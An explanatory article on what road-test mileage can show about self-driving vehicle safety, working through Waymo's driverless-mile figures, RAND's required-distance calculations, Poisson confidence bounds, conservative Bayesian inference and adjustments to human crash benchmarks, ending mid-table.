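# What road-test distance shows about the safety of self-driving vehicles, and why autonomous weapons have no equivalent test

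## What a claim about test distance contains

In a self-driving vehicle, software controls the steering, braking and accelerating. Companies that build these vehicles test them on public roads, and several publish the distance driven as evidence of safety. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes one of the more detailed figures. According to its Safety Impact page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million km) with no human in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026.

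A distance like that is hard to interpret without knowing which system drove it, on which roads, who was supervising and what the company counted as a failure. Waymo provides most of this information. The roads are in five metropolitan areas: Phoenix (92.1 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million). These add up to the full 271.3 million, so the total excludes driving anywhere else, although Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Waymo runs more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities. None of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also has few freeway miles, so it limits its crash analysis to surface streets, and in May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars operate around construction sites, according to the Tucson news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis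 in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

The system is the Waymo Driver, and the total combines the distance driven by every software release used in the service so far. Nobody supervises from inside the car, and nobody drives it remotely, according to Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. A car that encounters something unusual can still request information from a person elsewhere, which Waymo calls remote assistance. The failures are crashes, which Waymo sorts by outcome: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, a serious injury or death.

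Waymo calls these miles "rider-only", which is slightly misleading because many of the cars had no rider. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) prefer "driverless" for that reason in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the research institute of the American motor insurers (IIHS). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 to report that nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven empty. An empty car can still hit a pedestrian, but it has no passenger who could be injured.

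### Learned driving systems

Companies rely on road distance partly because of the kind of software they are testing. A learned driving system is driving software whose perception or decisions come largely from models trained on data rather than from hand-written rules. To build the part that recognises pedestrians, for example, engineers give a neural network a very large number of images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its output agrees with the marks. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so an engineer who opens the program finds only these numbers and the arithmetic that combines them, with no line to check for whether the system will recognise a child half hidden by a parked van.

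Conventional brake software comes with a written requirement (when the pedal passes this point, the pressure must reach that value within so many milliseconds), and a reviewer can check the code against it. No such document exists for the whole of driving. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, then in charge of vehicle systems safety at the car-parts maker Bosch, said that without a detailed specification of the right behaviour in all conditions, testers have trouble even defining a pass. They would have to decide, for example, how long a car should wait for someone standing at the kerb looking at a phone. Burton added that after a failure on the road, engineers may be unable to work out what state the system was in, because it is so complex or its workings are opaque.

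Formal verification uses mathematical proof and can cover every possible input to a program, but it needs very precise criteria and typically fails when the range of inputs is large or poorly defined. Burton expects it to help verify limited properties of certain components, such as the module that plans the car's behaviour. For the rest, developers have to run the system and watch what it does.

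### Levels of automation and kinds of mile

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the human driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system drives by itself in certain conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, no human needs to drive or take over as long as the vehicle stays within the conditions it was designed for. Level 4 is the highest level in use today, according to Teoh and colleagues.

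Those conditions are the operational design domain: the places, road types, speeds, weather and hours in which a system is meant to work. A high level of automation does not imply a wide domain. Tesla sells private owners a system that, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, can drive a car "almost anywhere". The company also states that the driver must actively supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous. Carscoops, a car news site, classes it as Level 2. Waymo's Level 4 system operates in a much smaller area, where it needs no driver.

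The level describes what a system is designed to do, but developers often test Level 4 cars with a person at the wheel. A claim about distance therefore has to state both the level and whether a person was at the wheel.

Supervised miles are those the system drives while a human sits ready to take over. A supervised mile without a crash is evidence about the system and the human together. If the human brakes in time, no crash is recorded, and an outsider who sees only the distance cannot tell how often this happened. The human does not always brake in time. In 2018 an Uber test car with an operator at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Teoh and colleagues, this was one of two crashes that were enough to shut down Level 4 programmes.

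Driverless miles are miles on public roads with no human in the driver's seat. They are much stronger evidence about the system itself, since nobody in the car can take over. Remote assistance weakens this evidence a little, and the federal crash reports that Teoh and colleagues used don't distinguish remote staff who give advice from those who operate the controls.

For simulated miles, a computer generates the road, the traffic and the signals that the car's sensors would receive. Engineers can repeat a simulated situation exactly, vary it many times and include collisions too dangerous to stage. What they learn depends on how faithful the simulation is, and Burton insists that developers must validate its accuracy before using it to justify less testing on real roads. Companies sometimes add simulated miles to road miles. Waymo credits its system with the experience of "hundreds of human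 lifetimes of driving", which includes both, although its 271.3 million driverless miles were all driven on real roads.

### Failure rates, assurance and the safety case

Distance is evidence of safety only when it is compared with a count of failures. The failure rate is the number of defined bad events per unit of exposure, and exposure is the amount of activity in which such an event could have happened, here miles driven. Over its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that human drivers would typically report to the police, a failure rate of two per million miles.

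The crash rate depends heavily on how a claim defines failure. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo gives a rate of 0.67 crashes per million miles if a crash with any reported injury counts as a failure, and 0.01 if only serious injuries and deaths count. The reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, at first included any physical contact. One described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues read the reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles from several companies between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have called the police in only 22% of them. A critic who counts every report and a company that counts only injuries could therefore give accurate rates for the same fleet that differ several-fold.

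A low failure rate describes only past performance. Someone deciding whether to release a system wants assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The usual way to justify that confidence is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle around a hospital campus, at up to 20 km/h and only in daylight. Its test shuttle has covered 50,000 km there without injuring anyone. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate might not be, and the shuttle could still injure someone in the next 1,000 km. A safety case would begin with the claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on this campus by day. It would then break that claim into smaller ones: that the shuttle detects pedestrians, including people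 in wheelchairs, that it can stop within the distance at which it detects them, and that it halts if a sensor fails. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as measured braking distances or trials with a sensor switched off. The 50,000 km would be one piece of evidence among these. If the company then moved the shuttle to a city street at night, that distance would not be evidence that it was safe there, because the stated use would have changed.

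Waymo makes the same distinction. It says that its crash statistics do not establish what level of safety is enough, and that it decides this before each release through an internal safety framework and a safety case. The mileage serves afterward as a check on whether that process worked.

### How distance became the usual public evidence

Road safety agencies have long measured human drivers' crashes per mile, so a developer that knows its own mileage has the denominator it needs to compare its vehicles with human drivers. Google's self-driving car project, the forerunner of Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 with test drivers aboard. From 2014 California required companies testing on its roads to report every crash, and NHTSA has required crash reports nationwide since 2021. These reports let outsiders calculate a crash rate for any company that disclosed its mileage.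 The RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that demonstrating a low death rate could take hundreds of millions of miles, far more than any self-driving fleet had driven by then.

Waymo's totals rose quickly after that, but the miles shifted from supervised to driverless. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* recounts that the company claimed about 20 million autonomous miles by early 2020. Almost all of them must have been supervised, since Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in all of 2020 and announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023. The driverless total was 7.14 million that October. It had reached 127 million by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and more than 220 million by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026).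 The company has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a pace that would cover the distance Google drove from 2009 to 2015 in under three days.

Other companies disclose less. The United States has no national requirement to report the distance that automated vehicles drive, so each operator decides whether to publish a total and what it includes. Baidu, the Chinese internet company behind the Apollo Go robotaxis, and Tesla both publish totals. The latest figures come from Baidu's third-quarter results (2026), an August press release from the company (2026), Kothari's article, and a report on Tesla's public counter in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*.

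| Fleet | Distance reported | As of | Human in the driver's seat? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 271.3 million miles (437 million km) | June 2026 | No | Waymo |
| Apollo Go, all driving | over 390 million km (242 million miles) | October 2026 | Some of the time | Baidu |
| Apollo Go, driverless only | over 240 million km (149 million miles) | August 2026 | No | Baidu |
| Tesla customers' cars | 18.0 billion miles (29 billion km) | November 2026 | Yes | Amar Ujala |
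| Tesla Robotaxi | over 10 million miles (16 million km) | December 2026 | Not stated | Kothari |

Baidu's driverless distance, the only part of its total comparable with Waymo's figure, is a little over half of Waymo's. Baidu's headline total looks close to Waymo's because it also includes "autonomous" kilometres that were not driverless. The October results give only this larger total, which comes from unaudited internal accounts.

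Tesla's 18 billion miles are more than sixty times Waymo's total, and all of them were driven with a person who was supposed to be watching. About 7.2 billion were on city streets. The total combines old and new software versions, so it does not show how far the current version has driven. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports growth from roughly 6 million miles in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025. Tesla values these miles largely as training data, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that about 10 billion of them may be needed for safe unsupervised driving at scale. His figure refers to how much experience the system needs to learn from, which is different from testing what it has learned. Carscoops noted that customers' cars were still at Level 2 when the fleet passed 10 billion miles in May 2026.

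The Robotaxi figure is harder to interpret. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported the first million in early September. Tesla's counter for rides without a safety monitor in the car passed 6 million miles on 24 November, and the company announced more than 10 million on 2 December. Kothari could not establish whether the new total included supervised driving or earlier testing. Four million miles in eight days, from the roughly 1,300 cars he cites, would be about 385 miles per car per day, compared with about 140 for Waymo's fleet. The 6 million and 10 million totals therefore probably measure different things.

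### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An example is a munition that circles over an area, recognises the signal of an enemy radar and dives on it without an operator's approval. A drone that a pilot steers onto its target by video link does not fit the definition. People compare autonomous weapons with self-driving vehicles because the engineering problems look alike. In both, software that increasingly relies on machine learning has to interpret sensor data in surroundings its developers do not control, and a mistake can kill someone who never agreed to the risk. Supporters of both technologies expect machines to do less harm because they lack human failings, such as drunkenness and distraction in drivers or fear and vengefulness in soldiers. Critics ask for proof before release. Car developers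 can offer miles driven and crash counts as partial evidence, which raises the question of what weapons developers could offer instead.

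## How much distance a safety claim needs

In 2013, motor vehicle crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car three times as deadly would still average about 30 million miles between deaths, so a developer could test it for years without learning how dangerous it was.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock started from Google's 1.3 million test miles. Other researchers had already compared these with human driving, but there were too few miles to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to show that self-driving cars' death rate is below some benchmark, to measure that rate with reasonable precision, and to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. The longest of these distances is about forty times the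 shortest.

### Driving without a failure

The shortest distance comes from assuming that nothing goes wrong. Let F be the probability of a failure, here a death, in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the probability of completing that mile without one. If F is the same for every mile and no mile affects the next, the probability of completing two miles without a failure is R × R, and for n miles it is Rⁿ. The longer the run, the less likely it would be for a car whose failure rate was at the benchmark. A tester who wants 95% confidence drives until that probability has fallen to 5%. Writing C for the confidence level, this means Rⁿ = 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives:

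n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. With C at 95%, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3.0. Dividing this by ln(R) gives 275 million miles.

The test has a 95% confidence level because a fleet exactly as deadly as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of passing it by driving 275 million miles without a death. The probability that a fleet that passes is safer than the benchmark could be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew about the cars beforehand.

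The formula gives about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and about 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components. Tests for more frequent failures require much less driving. At 95% confidence, the distance is 3.9 million miles for the human rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and 1.6 million for reported crashes (190 per 100 million). These are lower bounds, because a real fleet will have some injuries and crashes over that distance.

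Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Their time estimate is now out of date, because Waymo added more than 50 million driverless miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider this approximation acceptable in many practical cases, though a major software update or a move to another country can make it invalid.

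### Measuring the rate and beating human drivers

Once failures occur, the tester has to estimate the failure rate from a count that varies by chance. For rare, independent events, the typical variation is about the square root of the count, so a fleet that would average 100 deaths over some distance could easily record 90 or 110. Larger counts vary less in proportion to their size, so a precise estimate needs many failures.

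To estimate a rate within 20% at 95% confidence, the tester needs (1.96 / 0.2)² failures, or about 96. The 1.96 is used because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the average. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a test would have to cover 8.8 billion miles to record 96 deaths, and nobody would deliberately run a test in which that many people had to die.

Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving if the improvement is modest. The tester could wrongly conclude that the cars are safer or miss a real improvement. The confidence level limits the first error, while statistical power is the probability of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet 20% safer than human drivers, the study's table gives 11 billion miles at 95% confidence and 80% power. Over that distance, vehicles at the human rate would be involved in about 124 deaths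 and the safer fleet in about 99, a difference large enough to distinguish from random fluctuations.

The same study also gives 5 billion miles as the distance needed to show a 20% improvement, which is why accounts of it conflict. A test of that length has a statistical power of only 50%, so a fleet that was 20% safer would fail it half the time.

| What the test should show (at 95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
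| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate is at most the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is 20% better than the human rate (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are more than any of the distances needed for safety claims about injuries or crashes, but just short of the smallest distance needed for a claim about deaths.

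### Three divided by n

If a vehicle has driven a distance n without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence, called the confidence bound, is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. The campus shuttle in the introduction had covered 50,000 km without injuring anyone, so its bound is 3/50,000, or about one injury every 17,000 km. That is a high injury rate for a vehicle carrying patients, and the shuttle's record is too short to rule it out.

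If failures have occurred, a larger number replaces the 3. This number comes from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of rare, independent events when the average is known. The tester finds the average at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that few failures or fewer. This average is 4.74 for one failure, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. The table below applies these numbers to Waymo's distance.

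| Deaths in the record | Number to divide by n | Bound after 271.3 million miles (per 100 million) | Distance that brings the bound down to 1.09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 275 million miles |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.86 | 711 million |

At RAND's death rate, a fleet would average about 2.96 deaths in 271.3 million miles. It would still have a 5% chance of no deaths, so even a perfect record would only just meet the usual standard of evidence. A single death would raise the upper bound on the fleet's death rate to 1.75 per 100 million miles.

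Waymo's record is not perfect in this sense. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that, according to federal records, this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, in the Phoenix area, ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and a hit-and-run driver then struck and killed the rider (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona*, 2025). Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (August 2026) reports a third fatal crash, which happened outside the five areas that make up the 271.3 million miles.

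There may be other fatal crashes, because Waymo does not publish deaths separately. It says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. Its published percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death over the whole distance, so at most three of the crashes in its comparison could have been fatal. That count leaves out any crash for which Waymo has not yet obtained the police report.

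The San Francisco and Tempe deaths should both be counted, even though in each case someone else ran into the Waymo, because the human death rate includes every death, whoever caused it. Leaving blameless crashes out of Waymo's side only would bias the comparison. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 less severe crashes, which caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. With both deaths counted, the bound is 2.32 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with RAND's benchmark death rate would have two deaths or fewer over this distance about 43% of the time, so the death count alone cannot show whether Waymo's cars are better or worse than the benchmark.

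RAND's national rate is also the wrong benchmark for judging Waymo, and this section uses it only to illustrate the method. The rate includes freeways, rural roads, trucks and motorcycles (about 23 motorcyclists die per 100 million motorcycle miles), while Waymo compares itself with passenger vehicles on city streets. Waymo advises against using national averages because crash rates vary so much by place. Its human benchmark for serious-injury crashes is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A local benchmark for deaths could make the expected number of deaths much higher or lower than 2.96.

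### Why large differences show up early

The same fleet's record supports a much firmer conclusion about serious injuries. By the end of March 2026, after 220.6 million miles, Waymo reported 47 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.05%. These figures imply that about 50 such crashes were expected and about 3 occurred.

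The Poisson upper bound for three events is 7.75, about 15% of the expected 50, so the data support a reduction of at least 84% if the 50 is exact. Waymo uses a two-sided interval, which lowers this to about 82%, and errors in the human benchmark could lower it further. A reduction of at least roughly 80% is a fair reading. By the end of June the expected number had grown to about 58, and the actual number was still 3.

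Suppose instead that Waymo's cars had been 20% safer than human drivers. They would have averaged 40 serious crashes over the same distance, and chance alone could have produced anything from about 28 to 52. Nobody could have told from a result in that range whether the true average was 40 or 50.

The distance needed to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers falls steeply as the improvement grows. In RAND's formula, it is proportional to (1 − A) / A², where A is the improvement as a fraction. This factor is 20 for a 20% improvement, 2 for 50%, and 0.31 for 80%, so a fleet that is 80% safer needs about one sixty-fourth of the distance that a fleet 20% safer needs. Demonstrating a 5% improvement in the death rate takes 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". The formula rests on an approximation that works badly when the expected number of failures is small,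 so the ratio for large improvements is only a rough guide.

Waymo explains the same point with a school exam. In a district where 30% of pupils fail, a class of 20 would normally have six failures. Ten failures could be bad luck, but a single failure is too far from six for luck to be a good explanation. For a class of a given size, whether luck is a good explanation depends on how far the result is from the norm.

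The gap between Waymo's mileage and the billions of miles that humans drive in the same cities affects a safety comparison less than people sometimes think. Waymo took 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles and repeated its comparison with different amounts of human driving. Once the human mileage exceeded 100 million, the confidence interval hardly changed, because nearly all the uncertainty came from the 34 Waymo crashes.

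Even a large improvement in rare events is hard to establish from a very small sample. Waymo's June 2026 analysis included Atlanta for the first time, with 5.4 million miles. At the human rate, there would have been about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Waymo had none, which its tables list as a 100% reduction, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about 29% of the time. The same miles do provide convincing evidence of a reduction in crashes with any reported injury, since about 35 were expected and 5 were recorded.

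### From injuries to deaths

Critics of the RAND study argue that it overstates the problem by focusing on deaths. A car much better than a human driver at avoiding ordinary crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. If so, developers can learn a great deal from crashes and injuries within a few million miles, long before they have a useful count of deaths.

Waymo's figures provide some support for this. Crashes with any reported injury are down 82% and those with a serious injury or death are down 95%, so the improvement is larger for the more severe crashes. But the ratio of severe to minor crashes differs from that of human drivers. The June figures imply that about 5.7% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers would involve a serious injury or death, compared with about 1.6% of Waymo's. Using the human ratio to predict Waymo's serious injuries from its minor ones would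 therefore have overestimated them by a factor of more than three.

The error was on the safe side in this case, but it might not be for another system or a later version of this one. Human drivers have minor and fatal crashes for overlapping reasons, such as drink, tiredness and speed. A learned driving system might handle ordinary traffic extremely well and still fail to recognise some rare object at speed, and this weakness would not show up in its record of minor crashes. Injury data are therefore weaker evidence about deaths than about injuries, and using them to estimate deaths requires an argument about how the particular system fails.

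### Ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, showed that some systems require a failure rate so low that no feasible amount of testing can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini called such a requirement "ultra-high". Critical aircraft systems, for example, are expected to have a failure rate on the order of one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3 billion hours of failure-free operation to support that rate. That would take one system running day and night about 340,000 years, or a thousand copies about 340 years.

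A system may well be that reliable, but no one can know that from the test record alone. Aircraft engineers therefore also rely on other evidence, such as the quality of the design process and checks that the software meets its requirements.

Zhao and colleagues place self-driving cars in the same category. They suggest a likely target of about one death in 10 billion miles, roughly a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. Demonstrating this through road testing alone would take 30 billion miles without a death, or more than 140 years at 4 million miles a week. The other evidence is also harder to supply for learned driving systems, because conventional methods can verify them only in part.

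### Whether proof is the right demand

In a 2017 blog post, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued that a car should be shown to be unlikely to be much worse than a human driver before release, but need not be proven safer. Society treats teenage drivers this way. They get a licence after a very basic test, on the presumption that they will drive about as well as other teenagers, and lose it if their record is bad enough. Templeton proposed testing cars on tracks, in simulation and with safety drivers, then releasing them on a trial basis, monitoring them carefully, and withdrawing them if the incident rate is too high.

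His figure of a billion miles was the distance needed to show that a car is 10% safer. That is about right for injuries, for which RAND's formula gives roughly 720 million miles, but the formula gives 51 billion miles for deaths.

Templeton has a good point about the question being asked. Kalra and Paddock say that a test of whether cars are no more than slightly worse than human drivers might need fewer miles, if the cars are in fact better. The distance also falls as the tolerated death rate rises. It takes about 137 million miles without a death to rule out a death rate twice the human average, and about 27 million to rule out one ten times the average. Their RAND study also recommends pilot programmes and regulation that adapts as evidence comes in, which is close to what Templeton wants.

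Staged release monitors safety by counting harm to people who did not agree to take part, a drawback that the comparison with teenagers tends to hide. The monitoring can at least detect excess injuries quickly. At Waymo's average human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 5 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about 19 such crashes, and a fleet twice as dangerous would have about 38, a difference that an attentive operator would notice. Excess deaths would take longer to detect. A fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would average one death every 9 million miles, and one twice as dangerous could run for a long time before the count looked abnormal.

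The presumption about teenagers is also based on experience: millions of them have driven before, so a licensing authority knows roughly what to expect from the next one. A new learned driving system has no comparable population of earlier drivers. Before giving it the benefit of the doubt, a regulator would want to know how uncertain its safety is and what reduces that uncertainty, and the calculation can take this into account.

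### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown failure rate. An assessor starts with a prior, the probabilities before the road test, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. A posterior of 95% means that, given the prior and the results, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Most people mistakenly interpret ordinary statistical confidence this way.

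A full prior is hard to choose because it assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough about a new car to do that honestly. Statisticians often choose a standard curve for convenience, but any such curve contains assumptions that the assessor never meant to make. Data with many failures would outweigh those assumptions, but with few or no failures, the conclusion can depend mostly on the curve.

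Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by asking for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for cars, the assessor supplies these things:

- a design goal, ε, which is the failure rate that the developer was aiming for
- a prior confidence, θ, which is the probability, before road testing, that the car meets the goal
- a floor, the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

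Infinitely many priors fit this information. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim, so any other prior that fits would give at least as much confidence.

For a failure-free record, the worst case puts all the prior probability at two failure rates. A share θ has to sit at or below the goal, ε, and the least favourable place for it is exactly at ε, because that is the acceptable rate most likely to have produced a failure by now. The remaining 1 − θ lies above the goal, and the least favourable place for it is just above p, the bound the developer wants to claim, because a car there is as likely to produce a clean record as any car that fails the claim. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other prior consistent with the inputs gives a lower result.

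Take p as the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε as a hundredth of that, and θ as 90%. Before the test, the odds that the car is the good kind are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. A posterior of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The road test therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Over n miles, the good car avoids a death with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ and the bad car with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the odds grow by the ratio between them. Setting that ratio to the required value and taking logarithms gives, to a very close approximation:

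n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Here C is the desired posterior confidence. For a prior confidence θ of 90%, the numerator is ln(2.11), or 0.747. Dividing by 0.0000000108 gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance. For a prior confidence of 50%, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the numerator is ln(19), and the distance is 273 million miles. For 10%, it is 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report the same results for 90% and 10%, and the 273 million figure follows from their theorem.

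A car with the human death rate would complete the 69 million miles without a death 47% of the time, so the road test alone has only a 53% chance of exposing it. The assessor already had most of the 95% confidence before the test. If the assessor had started at 95%, the formula would require no test miles.

The result therefore depends on how well the prior is justified. Zhao and colleagues would base it on evidence such as simulation and the verification of safety subsystems. One such subsystem is a monitor that watches the main driving software and brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Its job is simple enough for engineers to build it without machine learning and check it by conventional methods. An assessor can then use the historical record to estimate what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out, after long use, to have no dangerous faults. The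 assessor should lower this figure if the systems are only loosely comparable. For a new kind of car, the list of truly similar systems may be very short, and it would be bold to start with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers.

The prior can also mislead if the developer's confidence already comes partly from the road test, because using it then counts the same miles twice. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior depends on whether the assessor wants to know the average failure rate or a bound, and that swapping the two priors produces answers that are too optimistic. With only these inputs, no number of clean miles supports a failure rate lower than the goal, ε.

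The method is most useful where the requirements are modest. Zhao and colleagues give the example of vehicles on farms or industrial sites, with a claim of one failure per 1,000 miles and a goal of one per 10,000. Starting from 90% prior confidence, the vehicles need to drive fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure to support the claim, while the rule of three requires about 3,000.

With 90% prior confidence that the car meets its safety goal, supporting the human rate at 95% confidence takes 69 million miles without a death under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, but about 1.56 billion miles with one death. The Poisson bound for one death is 435 million miles. A car that met such a demanding goal would almost never kill anyone, so a death counts heavily against the belief that the car meets it. How heavily depends on the lowest death rate assumed to be possible, which Zhao and colleagues set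 at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If that floor is one in 10¹² instead, the requirement drops to about 920 million miles, and no road test could show which floor is right.

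## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Researchers have to estimate the human crash rate, which the calculations so far have treated as known, and their choices can change it several-fold. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimates 1.27, although both start from police-reported crashes in California. The percentage reduction in crashes that a developer reports therefore depends on the human benchmark as well as on how its cars drove.

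### Making the two sides match

Minor crashes are a poor basis for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, so Waymo concentrates on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. A human driver may not report a dented bumper, but a robotaxi company has to report far slighter contact, and its sensors record it. According to the national estimate that both Waymo and IIHS use, about a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes are not reported to police. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's page gives two figures for the unreported share, 60% and 69.7%.

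Waymo also corrects the human injury rate for the missing reports. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, the police-recorded rate has to be divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo's corrected benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the uncorrected one would be about 2.56. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% below the corrected benchmark and 74% below the uncorrected one. If half of all injury crashes in these cities went unreported, the reduction would be 87%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from place to place and that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the estimate. It doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes those reductions slightly too small.

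Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose human drivers in some county have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown and has a rate of 2.0 is 17% better than this average, but 62% better than the 5.2 that human drivers would have on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment by weighting the human rate in each small area by the miles its own cars drove there, so the benchmark changes when the cars drive in different places. Its benchmark for San Francisco fell from 7.25 in the March 2026 edition to 6.71 in the June one, probably because the service was spreading to quieter parts of the Bay Area rather than because human drivers had become 7% safer in three months.

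The human and driverless data also have to cover the same kinds of roads and the same years. Waymo's cars made no driverless trips on freeways between 2021 and 2024, so in the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues removed freeways from both the human crashes and the human miles. Their human rate for the San Francisco area fell by a quarter, from 2.72 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2023 to 2.03 in 2024, so using the wrong year could skew the comparison.

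As with deaths, the counts for driverless cars and human drivers should both include every crash, whoever caused it. In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, and the researchers judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor to ten of them. Excluding the other 54 from Waymo's count, without a similar adjustment to the human count, would increase the calculated reduction from 68% to 95%.

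A less obvious mismatch is between crashes and crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the smaller number from a government summary makes a robotaxi fleet's crash rate look almost 80% higher, relative to human drivers, than it is.

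### Waymo's results

With these adjustments, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo had about 180, or 82% fewer. It also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

In a statement of 24 September 2026, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had been spared an injury. It based this on a difference of 841 injury crashes and assumed that each crash would have injured at least one person. "At least" is too strong, because 841 is a central estimate and depends on the correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the difference is about 510 crashes.

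The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
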